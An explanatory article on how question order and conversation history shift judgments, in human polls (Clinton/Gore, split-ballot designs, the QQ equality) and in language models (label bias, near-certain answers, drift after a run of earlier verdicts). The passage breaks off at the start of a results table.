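# How Conversation History Changes a Language Model's Judgment of the Same Claim

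## How order and context change answers in surveys, and the same question for models

A context effect occurs when material that comes before a question changes the answer. Survey researchers have measured such effects in people since the 1940s, mostly by asking the same questions in different orders. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text based on all the text in its input, which in a conversation includes the earlier turns as well as the current question. The model can therefore judge a claim valid in a new conversation but doubtful after fifty turns. The survey experiments provide a way to measure such shifts and some theory for predicting their direction.

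The American polling firm Gallup asked 1,002 people two questions on 6 and 7 September 1997. Half of them heard "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, Clinton's vice president. The other half heard the question about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% called Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it came second. Gore's figure fell from 68% when his name came first to 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second.

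Survey researchers call this design a split-ballot experiment. Random halves of a sample get different question orders or wordings, so the two halves should have about the same mix of party affiliations and moods. They will still differ somewhat by chance, but with roughly 500 people in each half, the standard error of a difference between them is about 3 points, so shifts of 7 and 8 points are hard to attribute to chance.

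The same inference is much weaker when respondents are not randomly split between question orders. CBS News asked an identical question about Bob Dole, then the Republican leader in the Senate, in January and February 1995, and his favorable rating rose from 20% to 40%. The question followed several about Clinton in January and one about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% of the public rated favorably, in February. In *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, Frankovic attributes the rise to the different preceding questions. She may well be right, but a month had passed and CBS had polled different people, so part of the rise could be a real change of opinion.

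The Clinton and Gore poll also shows how easy it is to miss an order effect. Clinton got 50% and Gore 60% in the half that heard about Clinton first, compared with 57% and 68% in the other half. A pollster who had used only one order would have reported a gap of 10 or 11 points and had no reason to suspect an order effect. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or using every order equally often. Averaged over both orders, Clinton gets about 54% and Gore 64%. Those averages still depend on context, since half the answers came after a question about the other man, but neither man has the better position in the order.

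### Toward the earlier material, or away from it

Clinton's rating rose when people were asked about him after Gore, who rated higher, and Gore's fell when people were asked about him after Clinton. Psychologists call this movement toward the earlier material assimilation, and movement away from it contrast. In a 2002 review, David W. Moore, who analyzed polls at Gallup, sorted order effects into four types by how ratings change between what he called the non-comparative context (asked first) and the comparative context (asked second). The shares below come from Wang and Busemeyer's tables, which exclude respondents without an opinion, so the figures for Clinton and Gore are slightly higher than those above.

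| Moore's type | Pair of questions | First topic: asked first → second | Second topic: asked first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton honest / Gore honest | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% |
| Contrast | Gingrich honest / Dole honest | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% |
| Additive | Many whites dislike blacks / many blacks dislike whites | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose in the Hall of Fame / Joe Jackson in the Hall of Fame | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% |

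The pair of questions about Dole and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, dates from March 1995 and is an example of contrast. Dole led by 21 points when each man came first and by about 31 when each came second. Most of the increase came from Gingrich's 7-point drop when he followed Dole. Dole's rise of under 3 points when he followed Gingrich is well within chance for a sample of this size.

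Question order can also affect answers to only one question of a pair. Gallup later asked whether the administrations of George W. Bush and of Clinton had done all that could be expected to prevent terrorist attacks. In Moore's *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, 48% said yes for Bush when his administration came first and 35% when it came second, while the figures for Clinton hardly changed (34% and 30%). Moore speculates that a question about a former president makes people think of the current one, so respondents compared Clinton with Bush even when the Clinton question came first. If so, the wording of a question can prompt a comparison even when no other question precedes it.

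Researchers found a much larger shift in 1948, when they asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When people had first been asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Like earlier researchers, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the difference to a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it awkward for people to refuse one side a right they have just claimed for the other.

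The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, prints counts from which the shares follow. About 57% would admit Russian reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second, a shift of 19 points where the 1948 one had been 36. For American reporters the share fell from about 83% to 66%. (This reading follows Smith's text; the column headings in his table give the two orders the other way round.)

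Smith asked whether the order effect comes from the mention of the earlier topic or from the answer a person gave to it. Among people willing to admit Russian reporters, nearly everyone also wanted American reporters admitted, 96% in one order and 99% in the other. Among those who refused the Russians, 40% wanted American reporters admitted when that question came first, but only 22% did when it came second. So the effect came almost entirely from people who had just said no and then stayed consistent with that answer. However, the order also changed how many people refused the Russians, from 43% of the sample in one order to 24% in the other, so the two groups of refusers are not made up of the same kinds of people. Smith found a similar concentration in three other pairs of questions. This matters for conversations with a model because the history contains the model's own earlier answers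 as well as the topics.

Stark and colleagues tested how widely such effects occur, using 14 samples from 12 countries with 25,640 respondents between 2013 and 2015. To test the evenhandedness effect, they used a pair of questions from 1947 about whether businesses and labor unions may spend money to help or defeat political candidates. In 1947, support for business spending rose from 13% to 24% when the union question came first, and support for union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the business question came first. In the United States in 2014, each figure moved in the same direction as in 1947, by five to six points.

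The more telling prediction is that if people try to treat two sides alike, question order should matter only where they rate the sides differently to begin with. In four of the 11 samples that got these questions, from Germany, Norway and Sweden, respondents rated businesses and unions about equally, and no order effect appeared. In the other seven, support for at least one side shifted with question order, though the results from Iceland only half fit the predicted pattern.

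Their second pair of questions concerned abortion, and the results supported the order effect more than the usual explanations for it. Asking first about a serious defect in the baby lowers support for abortion when a married woman simply wants no more children. The drop was 12.6 points in 1979. It reappeared in every new sample but Japan's, 13 of 14, and ranged from 3 to 21 points, though in one of the two American samples it fell just short of statistical significance. The usual explanations are that the weaker reason seems weaker still after the stronger one, or that respondents take the second question to exclude the case they have already dealt with. Both require people to find a birth defect the better reason, but the drop still appeared among Danes, Norwegians and Swedes, who accepted the two reasons about equally often.

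Question order changed the level of support far more than it changed comparisons between countries. Across countries, answers to a question asked first correlated between .91 and .99 with answers to the same question asked second, so either order would have produced nearly the same ranking of countries.

### The inclusion/exclusion model

The polls don't make clear why asking about Gore first improves opinions of Clinton, while asking about Dole first worsens opinions of Gingrich. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed an explanation for both effects in *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (1991). They argued that a person who has to judge something on the spot forms a temporary picture of it and a standard to compare it with. Both draw on the part of the person's knowledge that comes to mind easily, and a preceding question affects what that is.

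If the person includes the recalled material in their picture of the target, the judgment moves toward it. If they leave it out, the judgment can move away from it for two reasons. The picture may lack something good or bad that it would otherwise have included, which Schwarz and Bless call a subtraction effect, or the excluded material may become the standard of comparison. Researchers can tell these apart because a changed standard should also affect judgments of related targets, whereas a subtraction should affect only the one target. Schwarz and Bless assume that people include recalled material by default and exclude it only when something in the task prompts them to. They also expect included material to shift the judgment less when the picture already contains a lot of other information.

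Their test used Richard von Weizsäcker, then president of West Germany and one of the most respected members of the Christian Democratic Party. He had belonged to the party for decades, but his office required him to stay out of party politics, so a question could truthfully associate him with the party or set him apart from it. Some participants had to name the party he had belonged to for more than 20 years. Others had to name the office that set him apart from party politics. A third group got no question about him. These participants then rated the Christian Democrats' politicians from 1 to 11. The average was 5.2 without a question about Weizsäcker, 6.5 after the party question and 3.4 after the office question. Other participants rated the rival Social Democrats, and those averages stayed between 6.2 and 6.3 in all three conditions, which points to subtraction rather than a changed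 standard. Each group had only 19 to 25 people.

A companion experiment varied the breadth of the category being judged. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked some students to name politicians involved in a recent German scandal, then had all the students rate their trust in politicians. Naming them first lowered trust in politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4 on an 11-point scale, because those politicians belong to that category. It raised trust in three named politicians who had no part in the scandal from 4.9 to 5.6, because each named politician is a category of one, so the politicians in the scandal can serve only as a comparison. With 32 students, eight per group, the rise alone is not significant at the usual threshold (p < .08), but the difference between the two effects is.

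The students also gave a second rating, which was in line with the first. Those who had been asked about the scandal and had rated the three named men fairly high then rated politicians in general 5.5, compared with 4.1 among students who had not been asked about the scandal. So thinking about the scandal lowered or raised trust in politicians in general, depending on whether students rated them before or after the three named men.

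Later evidence is mixed. *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, a follow-up by Bless, Igou and colleagues, a team that included both original authors, again found that an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in specific others. Both effects weakened when participants had more relevant examples in mind. Outside the laboratory, in *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) questioned the same people before and just after a real scandal broke during an election campaign. Trust in other politicians fell among those supporters of the candidate involved who knew most about the scandal. This agrees with the assimilation half of the theory, although researchers cannot randomly assign exposure to a real scandal.

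In a 1991 test of a related prediction, Schwarz and two other colleagues asked people to rate their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two ratings were much more closely correlated when the relationship question came first, as one would expect if people then include the relationship in their picture of their life. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2018, and records it as a failure. The effect was slightly reversed, at −0.07 compared with 0.48 in the original, on a scale that compares two correlations.

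The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because it can accommodate either assimilation or contrast unless a researcher settles beforehand what people will include in their picture of what they are judging. Clinton and Gore are named individuals, so by the logic of the scandal experiment each should have served as a standard for the other and produced contrast, but they produced assimilation. People may think of a president and his vice president as one administration and include each in their picture of the other. Moore's explanation, that the public saw the two as much alike, is close to this. But Gingrich and Dole led the same party in the two houses of Congress, and they produced contrast. The theory is most useful where the experiment itself controls what people include, as the two questions about Weizsäcker did.

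### The same comparison with a model

Survey researchers need two groups of people because nobody can hear a question for the first time twice. With a language model the comparison is more direct. One side of it is a fresh context: the claim goes to the model in a new conversation with no earlier turns. On the other side the same claim, in the same words, comes after a conversation history, which means everything in the model's input before the current question, including earlier user turns, the model's own replies and any documents it has read. The shift is the difference between the two:

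shift = P(valid | claim, history) − P(valid | claim, fresh context)

Here P(valid | …) is the probability that the model answers "valid" given what follows the bar. A researcher can estimate it by asking many times and counting how often the model answers "valid", or read it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, if the provider makes these available.

Suppose the claim is that a town's buses lost passengers because fares went up. In 100 new conversations, the model answers "valid" 70 times. In 100 others, the claim comes after twenty weak arguments on unrelated subjects, all of which the model has rejected, and the model answers "valid" 55 times. The shift is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15. This is assimilation, because the verdict on the claim moved toward the verdicts on the earlier arguments. If the count had risen to 80, the shift would have been +0.10, and that would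 be contrast, because the claim would have looked better beside the weak arguments. Telling the two apart requires knowing both the sign of the shift and whether the earlier arguments were weak or strong.

Some studies report a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the most common answer differs between fresh context and history. It can hide a large shift and exaggerate a small one. In the bus example, "valid" is still the most common answer at 55 out of 100, so the change doesn't count as a flip, while a move from 52 to 48 would. Saturation, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, causes a different problem. If the probability of "valid" falls from 0.999 to 0.990, the shift is less than one percentage point, but the odds against "valid" have grown about tenfold.

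In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) applied the two-order design of the Gallup polls to a language model to test the QQ equality, a rule that human answers roughly obey. He points out that such studies usually treat the probability one model assigns to an answer as though it were the share of a population giving that answer, without saying so. In a poll, 50% for Clinton means that about half of the people said yes, but a model's probability may not behave like such a share. In Kang's own trial, the model was close to certain on nearly every pair of questions, so there was hardly any spread of answers to analyze.

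A thousand answers from one model about the same claim after the same history show fairly precisely how that model treats that claim in that context, but not how it would treat another claim or a reworded history. To support a general conclusion, a researcher has to vary the claims, histories and phrasings, because these, rather than the repeated answers, correspond to the respondents in a poll. The researcher can calculate how many of each the experiment needs, much as a pollster calculates sample size.

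Unlike a pollster, a researcher can put every version of a question to the same respondent, because a model starts each new conversation with no trace of the previous one (provided that the product does not carry notes over between conversations). A poll yields an average over many people, which hides shifts that cancel out. In Smith's example, asking people first whether they felt powerless and ignored lowered their confidence in major companies overall, and by as much as 23 points among those with middling scores on these items. Among those who felt no such alienation, confidence rose by about 11 points. Smith could detect this only by dividing the respondents according to an earlier answer. With a model, a researcher can compute the shift for each claim separately and see whether some go up while others go down.

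A conversation is also much longer than a pair of poll questions. Smith cites survey experiments in which an earlier question still affected answers to a later one when several other questions came between them, so there is no reason to expect that only the last turn affects a model's judgment.

### Drift and proper updating

A model should become less confident in a claim when the conversation has turned up good evidence against it, so a model whose answer never changed would be a poor one. Such a change is proper updating, whereas drift is a context effect that the evidence in the history does not justify.

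In simple cases, probability theory can separate a justified shift from drift exactly. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.70 for the claim about the buses, or odds of 7 to 3. The history then includes passenger counts showing that the decline began before fares rose, and such counts are half as likely if the claim is true as they are if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds halve to 3.5 to 3, a probability of about 0.54, so the counts justify a shift of −0.16. An observed shift of −0.15 would be almost exactly right. If the history instead contained twenty rejected arguments about other matters, the justified shift would be zero, and the same −0.15 would all be drift. If the model fell to 0.30 after reading the counts, the shift would be −0.40, of which −0.24 goes beyond what the evidence supports. If it stayed at 0.70, it would have moved too little.

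Being asked one question gives no evidence about the answer to a different one. Wang and Busemeyer make the related point that if a person's answers follow ordinary probability theory, the chance of saying yes to both of two questions is the same in either order, because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". Such a theory can produce an order effect only if the order itself is added as a further fact, which restates the effect without explaining it.

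Few real histories are as clean as the bus example. Smith describes a "propaganda effect," in which an earlier question gives the respondent new information. His example asks people whether they knew that 50,000 Americans die each year because of drunk drivers, and then whether they favor tougher penalties. Someone who did not know the figure has learned something relevant, so a change of answer is to that extent reasonable. But the questionnaire's writer chose that fact and left out others. The baseball pair in the table has a similar flaw as a test of pure order. Before each question, Gallup explained why the player was ineligible for the Hall of Fame (gambling on games in one case, taking money to lose the World Series in the other). By the second question, respondents had heard both explanations, so no one can say how much of the 12-point drop comes from the order and how much from the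 added information.

The reporters question is harder still. A person who agrees to admit Communist reporters only after thinking about American ones has learned no new facts, but has been reminded of fairness to both sides, which many would accept as relevant. It is therefore not clear that 37% was the truer figure. The same problem arises with models. If someone earlier in the conversation pointed out a flaw in the reasoning that the model had missed in a fresh context, judging the claim less favorably is an improvement, even though the model received no new data.

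Even a history about other topics may carry some information about the next claim. If a model has just rejected twenty arguments in a row, that may be evidence that they come from a collection of bad ones and that the next will be bad too. An experimenter can guard against this by stating in the prompt that the items come in random order from a balanced set, and by putting each claim after strong arguments as often as after weak ones. Histories are easiest to interpret when they give the model no good reason to change its judgment, because it is usually unclear how large a justified change should be.

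## Two poll questions put to a model in both orders

Kang's test of the QQ equality comes closest to repeating the Gallup experiment on a language model. The model answers two poll questions in each order, with its first answer left in the conversation when it answers the second.

### The QQ equality

Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B. Some people answer yes to one and no to the other. The QQ equality ("QQ" stands for "quantum question") says that the share of such people is the same in both orders:

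P(A yes, B no | A first) + P(A no, B yes | A first) = P(A yes, B no | B first) + P(A no, B yes | B first)

The left side minus the right side is q, so q = 0 when the equality holds exactly. In the Clinton and Gore poll, among people who said yes or no to both questions, 22.1% gave different answers for the two men when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. The order effect came from people who gave the same answer for both men. Asking about Gore first raised the share calling both honest from 49% to 56% and lowered the share calling neither honest from 29% to 21%.

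Probability theory does not require this equality, since different people answered in each order. The standard error of q is about 3 points with samples of this size, so a gap of 0.3 points is partly luck, and one poll could not establish the equality. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested it on 72 datasets: four Gallup polls, 66 Pew Research Center surveys and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The equality held closely when the second question came right after the first, with no new information in between.

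The rule fails outside those conditions. Inside Science reported that it broke down in a survey with a third question between the two. It also failed for the baseball pair, which came with background information. Wang and Busemeyer's figures for that pair show that 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently in one order and 19% in the other. Most real conversations with a model are more like these two cases, because other turns come between the questions and bring new information.

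Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics. It represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction, or a set of directions, in the same space. Giving an answer turns the arrow to fit that answer, and the next answer depends on where the arrow now points, so order matters. The symmetry of these turns makes q zero for any pair of questions. Wang claims only that this mathematics describes the answers, not that the brain is a quantum computer.

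### A second answer that copies the first

A much simpler mechanism also satisfies the equality. Suppose people say yes to A with probability u and to B with probability v when that question comes first. In either order, they repeat their first answer on the second question with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first.

The two answers can differ only if the person does not copy, which has probability 1 − r. They then differ if one independent answer is yes and the other no, so

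P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this unchanged, so it is the same in both orders and q = 0. There is still an order effect. When B comes second, the probability of yes is ru + (1 − r)v, and subtracting v gives

shift in B = r(u − v)

The shift in A is r(v − u), the same size in the opposite direction. Copying therefore always produces assimilation, and the effect is largest when the two topics start far apart.

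The model fits the published Clinton and Gore percentages well. Clinton's gain of 7 points and Gore's loss of 8, from a starting gap of 18, give r = 0.39 and r = 0.44. With r = 0.4, the model predicts 57.2% for Clinton and 60.8% for Gore, and Gallup found 57% and 60%. The fit is looser among people who answered yes or no to both questions. Clinton's shift gives r of about 0.23 and Gore's gives 0.42, though that difference could be chance. Estimating r from how often the answers differed gives 0.54. This estimate is probably too high, because the model assumes that opinions of the two men are unrelated unless a person copies, but someone who trusts a president is likely to trust his vice president anyway.

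Copying doesn't explain the results for other pairs. It would have raised Gingrich's rating after the question about Dole, who rated higher, but Gingrich's rating fell. In the pair about racial hostility, both figures rose when their questions were asked second, and copying can't raise both. Yet both pairs satisfy the equality within sampling error. Wang and colleagues tested a repeat-choice model of this kind across their datasets. It predicts that order effects grow in proportion to the difference between the two questions' rates when each is asked first. According to Kang's account of their supplementary material, the correlation was .04, so they rejected the model.

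The quantum model is not the only possible explanation of the equality. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with a wider class of repeat-choice models that also lead to the equality and fit the data about as well. It also argues that pooling different kinds of respondents can make a correct model look wrong. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, explain the equality with ordinary probability plus random noise and priming from the earlier question. So if a language model satisfied the equality, that would not show that it reaches its answers the way people do.

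A violation is also ambiguous, because a habit of repeating "no" more readily than "yes" would be enough to cause one. Kang shows that for a respondent with this habit, q = (r_no − r_yes)(u − v), where r_no and r_yes are the copying rates and u and v are the starting rates. With copying rates of 0.5 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes," and starting rates of 0.7 and 0.4, q is 0.09.

### How Kang ran the two orders

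Kang used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model with about four billion parameters. Anyone can download it and read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. He gave it 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, and three repeated survey pairs with other names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The other five were new. One pair asked whether each of two job candidates should get an interview, the first with a two-year gap in employment and the second with five job changes in six years.

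For the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model had to answer with only the letter A or B.

1. Ask the first question and read the probabilities of the two letters, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
2. Make two copies of the conversation. In one, write "yes" into the history as the model's own reply, and in the other write "no" (each as the matching letter).
3. Ask the second question in both copies and read the probabilities again.
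4. Multiply along each path. If the model says yes to Clinton with probability 0.9, and after that yes says no to Gore with probability 0.2, then "yes, then no" has probability 0.18.
5. Repeat all of this with the questions in the other order.
6. Swap the letters, so that "A = Yes, B = No" becomes "A = No, B = Yes," run everything again, translate the letters back into answers and average the two sets of results.

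No pollster can carry out the second step. Smith could only compare people who had chosen different first answers themselves. Here the same model continues from a yes and from a no, with everything else unchanged, so the difference between the two copies is due entirely to the earlier answer. Kang mostly reports totals that combine the two copies, and a reply the model would hardly ever give has almost no effect on those totals.

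The sixth step is a form of counterbalancing, and it has two gaps. One is that option A is always listed first, so swapping the letters also changes the printed order. If the swap changes the answer, the cause could be the letter or the position. The other is that the letters keep the same meaning throughout a conversation, so a repeated letter is always a repeated opinion. If the model tends to repeat itself, this design doesn't show whether it is repeating the letter or the opinion. Changing what the letters mean between the first question and the second would separate the two.

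### Near-certain answers

Kang counts a pair as saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points he measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. For eight pairs, he could also tell the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey. With that instruction, seven of the eight were saturated. The share of points above 0.99 on those eight pairs hardly changed, from 78% without the instruction to 79% with it.

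The instruction changed many of the answers. For one pair from 1979, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value, because the two answers now almost always agreed in one order and almost always differed in the other. So asking for an average American's answers changed which answers the model was likely to give, but didn't make those answers less certain.

None of this came from an obvious technical fault. The model put less than a millionth of its probability on anything other than the two permitted answers, and in spot checks the answers it generated matched the probabilities. Kang's experiment can't separate the several possible causes he lists, including the training that makes a model answer instructions decisively, a built-in preference for certain letters, and firm views on these questions.

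If q counts as zero when it is within 0.02 of zero, the equality held for five pairs and failed for 13. Much of this apparent difference from people depends on which letter stood for which answer. Of the 13 pairs with lettered answers, four satisfied the equality under one assignment of letters and violated it under the other. The Clinton and Gore pair violated it in opposite directions under the two assignments. Its q was −0.56 when A meant yes and +0.92 when A meant no, so the average of +0.18 is far from both values.

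The five pairs that satisfied the equality are no easier to interpret. Order barely affected the answers to three of them, so a model with a fixed answer to everything would have passed as well. A fourth is a survey pair that Kang classes under reciprocity. When its second question came first, the model answered no to both with near certainty. When its first question came first, it answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. The equality held because the second answer always matched the first, as in the copying model with r = 1. The letters still mattered a great deal. The order effects that Kang gives for each assignment of letters imply that the probability of yes to the first question was about 0.68 with one assignment and 0.09 with the other.

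### The same pairs in people and in the model

For three of the pairs, the model's shifts can be compared with the human shifts in Wang and Busemeyer's tables. Each figure is the change in percentage points when a question is asked second instead of first.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest / Gore honest | +5.3 / −9.5 | −28.0 / +46.2 |
| Many whites dislike blacks / many blacks dislike whites | +12.3 / +9.9 | 21.6 and 19.0, in opposite directions |
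| Affirmative action for minorities / for women | +6.9 / −5.4 | +0.5 / 0.0 |

The human figures for affirmative action come from a laboratory experiment with about 110 people per order. That sample is small enough that the pattern could be due to chance, but an earlier national survey also found it.

In the first row, the model moved the opposite way from people. Clinton lost ground after the question about Gore, and Gore gained after the question about Clinton. This assumes that question A is about Clinton. Kang's list of items gives the year, 1997, and the type of effect but doesn't name the two men. In the matching British pair, question A is about Blair, the prime minister, so Clinton is the natural counterpart. If question A were about Gore, the model's shifts would be in the same direction as people's but still about five times as large. The second row does not depend on this assumption,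 because people's answers rose for both questions, while the model's rose for one and fell for the other.

Whether the model's shift on Clinton and Gore was contrast remains unknown, because Kang's tables don't give its first-position ratings of the two men.

That shift went in the same direction under both assignments of letters. The two men's shifts totaled 0.56 under one assignment and 0.92 under the other. The average, 0.74, equals the pooled total, which can happen only if neither man's shift changed sign when the letters changed. With Blair and Brown the pattern reversed, as Blair gained 49 points in second place and Brown lost 31. Nearly all of that came from one assignment of letters, where the two shifts totaled 1.56, compared with 0.05 under the other. The racial hostility pair was equally lopsided, with totals of 0.82 and 0.01. When answers are nearly certain, a pooled shift of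 about 50 points can mean that the answer reversed completely under one assignment and did not change under the other.

### Letters, positions and presentation

Researchers had found label effects of this kind in earlier models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. Every model they tested for a label preference favored the option labeled A, and the small models favored it most strongly. The preference remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions in the list. When they averaged over every order of the options, the models' answers were spread almost evenly, whatever the question.

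Near-certain answers like Kang's can still average 50%. A model that always picks the letter A answers yes when A stands for yes and no when A stands for no, so its average is 50%. In a table of results, this looks like a divided opinion, though the model has expressed no opinion. A researcher who counterbalances therefore has to report the result for each assignment as well as the average.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. Some alterations are known to change people's answers, such as reversing the options or asking whether to "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it. Others, such as typing errors, leave people's answers unchanged. No model reproduced the human pattern on all five of the biases tested, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to at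 least some of the typing errors. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which had further training on human preferences, were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to typing errors. These experiments altered one question at a time, so they did not directly test the effect of question order, and the models are now several generations old.

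The underlying problem persists in later models. Huang (2026) points out that in an ordinary yes-or-no question, the verdict, the word "yes" and its place in the list all change together. If a model says yes to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", flipping the question once doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Huang varies the direction of the question, the printed order and the label independently, which gives eight versions of each question. The same approach would fill the first gap in Kang's letter swap.

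*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared fresh contexts with longer histories on a much larger scale. Ten models each played 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Studies and rated their feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models received the questions in three ways: each in a new conversation, one after another in the same conversation, or all together in one prompt. Three runs produced about 10.8 million answers in total.

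The researchers then measured how far the spread of the model's answers within each demographic group was from the spread of the human answers, in points on the 100-point scale. For nine of the ten models, the two were closer when the questions were asked one after another than when each was asked in a new conversation. For Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, the distance was 14.7 points with new conversations, 14.2 in sequence and 13.6 with all questions at once. For the model Kang used, the corresponding distances were 15.2, 13.8 and 15.6. Errors for individual participants changed much less.

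So the earlier questions and answers changed the model's later answers. The answers given in sequence were closer to human answers, but this doesn't show which way any particular rating moved, or how much of the change came from the questions and how much from the model's own replies. It also doesn't mean they are more correct. The real participants also rated many groups in one interview, so their answers may contain context effects that are absent when the model answers in a new conversation.

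For one simulated participant, the sequence needed about 8,200 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 4,300 for separate conversations and 700 for the single prompt. The single prompt uses the least input, but the model sees every question before answering any, so it can't simulate a conversation in which the topics come up one at a time.

### What Kang's experiment can and cannot show

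An order experiment can still detect complete reversals when a model's answers are nearly certain. If a model says yes with probability 0.999 in a fresh context and no with probability 0.999 after another question, we can tell that order has changed the answer even without a theory of response distributions. Kang found shifts of this size on several pairs. Such an experiment can't show how strongly order affects answers that did not reverse.

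Repeating the question does not help, because every sample comes from the same lopsided distribution. Kang suggests combining many personas or several models to restore some of the variety of a human population, and reporting results for each one, since opposite effects can cancel in the average. A researcher interested in one model's judgment of a claim needs only claims on which the model is undecided in a fresh context, or a rating scale instead of a forced yes or no.

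The results also come from one small model answering 18 pairs of English questions without reasoning first. Other models, even those of similar size, may behave quite differently. When Kreutner and colleagues reversed the list of options in repeated tests, 50% of answers stayed the same for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), 8% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and 68% for a Mistral model (7 billion).

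## The same item judged after a run of verdicts or beside an earlier score

Kang's model had answered only one question before the one he measured. A model that reviews code or moderates comments often has dozens of its own verdicts in the history, because operators send many items through one conversation to avoid repeating the instructions. Sid-Ali Temkit's 2026 study AMEL ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") measured how a run of earlier verdicts changes the next one. The data and code are on GitHub as chutapp's *AMEL*.

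Temkit wrote 63 test items, 21 in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether an online comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each domain had clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous items. The model judged every item in a fresh context and again after histories of 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns containing verdicts on other items. In some histories 90% of these verdicts were "no", in others 90% were "yes", and in the rest they were evenly split. Temkit constructed the histories in advance and kept the verdicts accurate, so bad code got a "no" and good code a "yes". The experiment repeated each condition ten times and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for a total of 84,088 calls.

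### How much the answers changed

The flip rate was 15.3%, counted over every combination of model, item, type of history and length. Some flips happen by chance when a model is nearly undecided, but only about 6% of the observations came from such cases. Even if half of those flipped by chance, they would account for about 3 of the 15.3 percentage points.

Temkit's main measure is a score for each combination, based on how far the probability of one answer moved from its fresh-context value. The effect size d, which is the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was −0.17, with a 95% interval of −0.21 to −0.13 after allowing for repeated use of the same items. The effect was strongest for code (−0.24) and about half as strong for meals and comments. Larger models from the same company tended to show smaller effects. At OpenAI, d was −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for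 GPT-5.2, and at Anthropic it was −0.22 for Haiku 4.5 and −0.17 for Opus 4.6. Of Google's two models, the larger showed the larger effect, though Temkit had far fewer answers from them.

Temkit left out the roughly 7% of answers that Temkit's software couldn't classify as a clear yes or no. Most of these came from two models that tended to attach conditions to their replies. If all the excluded answers had gone against the effect, d would have been −0.03, and if all had gone with it, −0.32. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on these answers.

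History mattered more when the model was unsure to begin with. Temkit measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten fresh-context answers:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" answers. H is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. H was 0 for about 88% of the observations, the same kind of saturation that Kang encountered, and d for those observations was −0.15. Where H was above 0.76, which, with ten usable answers, means that at least three disagreed with the majority, d was −0.36.

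Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between H and the size of the shift regardless of direction, but this figure overstates the link. If a model says "yes" half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed. A model that always gives the same answer has no such noise. But the noise is equally likely to go in either direction, so it can't explain why d was −0.36 for the uncertain cases and −0.15 for the certain ones.

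Items that look borderline to a person are often not borderline to a model. In 79% of the observations on items that Temkit had labeled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer every time in a fresh context. An operator therefore has to ask the model several times or read its probabilities to find the verdicts most at risk, rather than pick out the items that look difficult.

### Which way the answers moved

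Temkit concludes that models shift toward the more common verdict in the conversation, and that even a balanced history pushes them toward "no". But under the study's own formula, the scores indicate the opposite. Each score is the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly negative or balanced histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. A negative score after a mostly negative history therefore means that "no" became less likely.

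| History | What the score measures | Mean score | Implied change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | Change in P("no") | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
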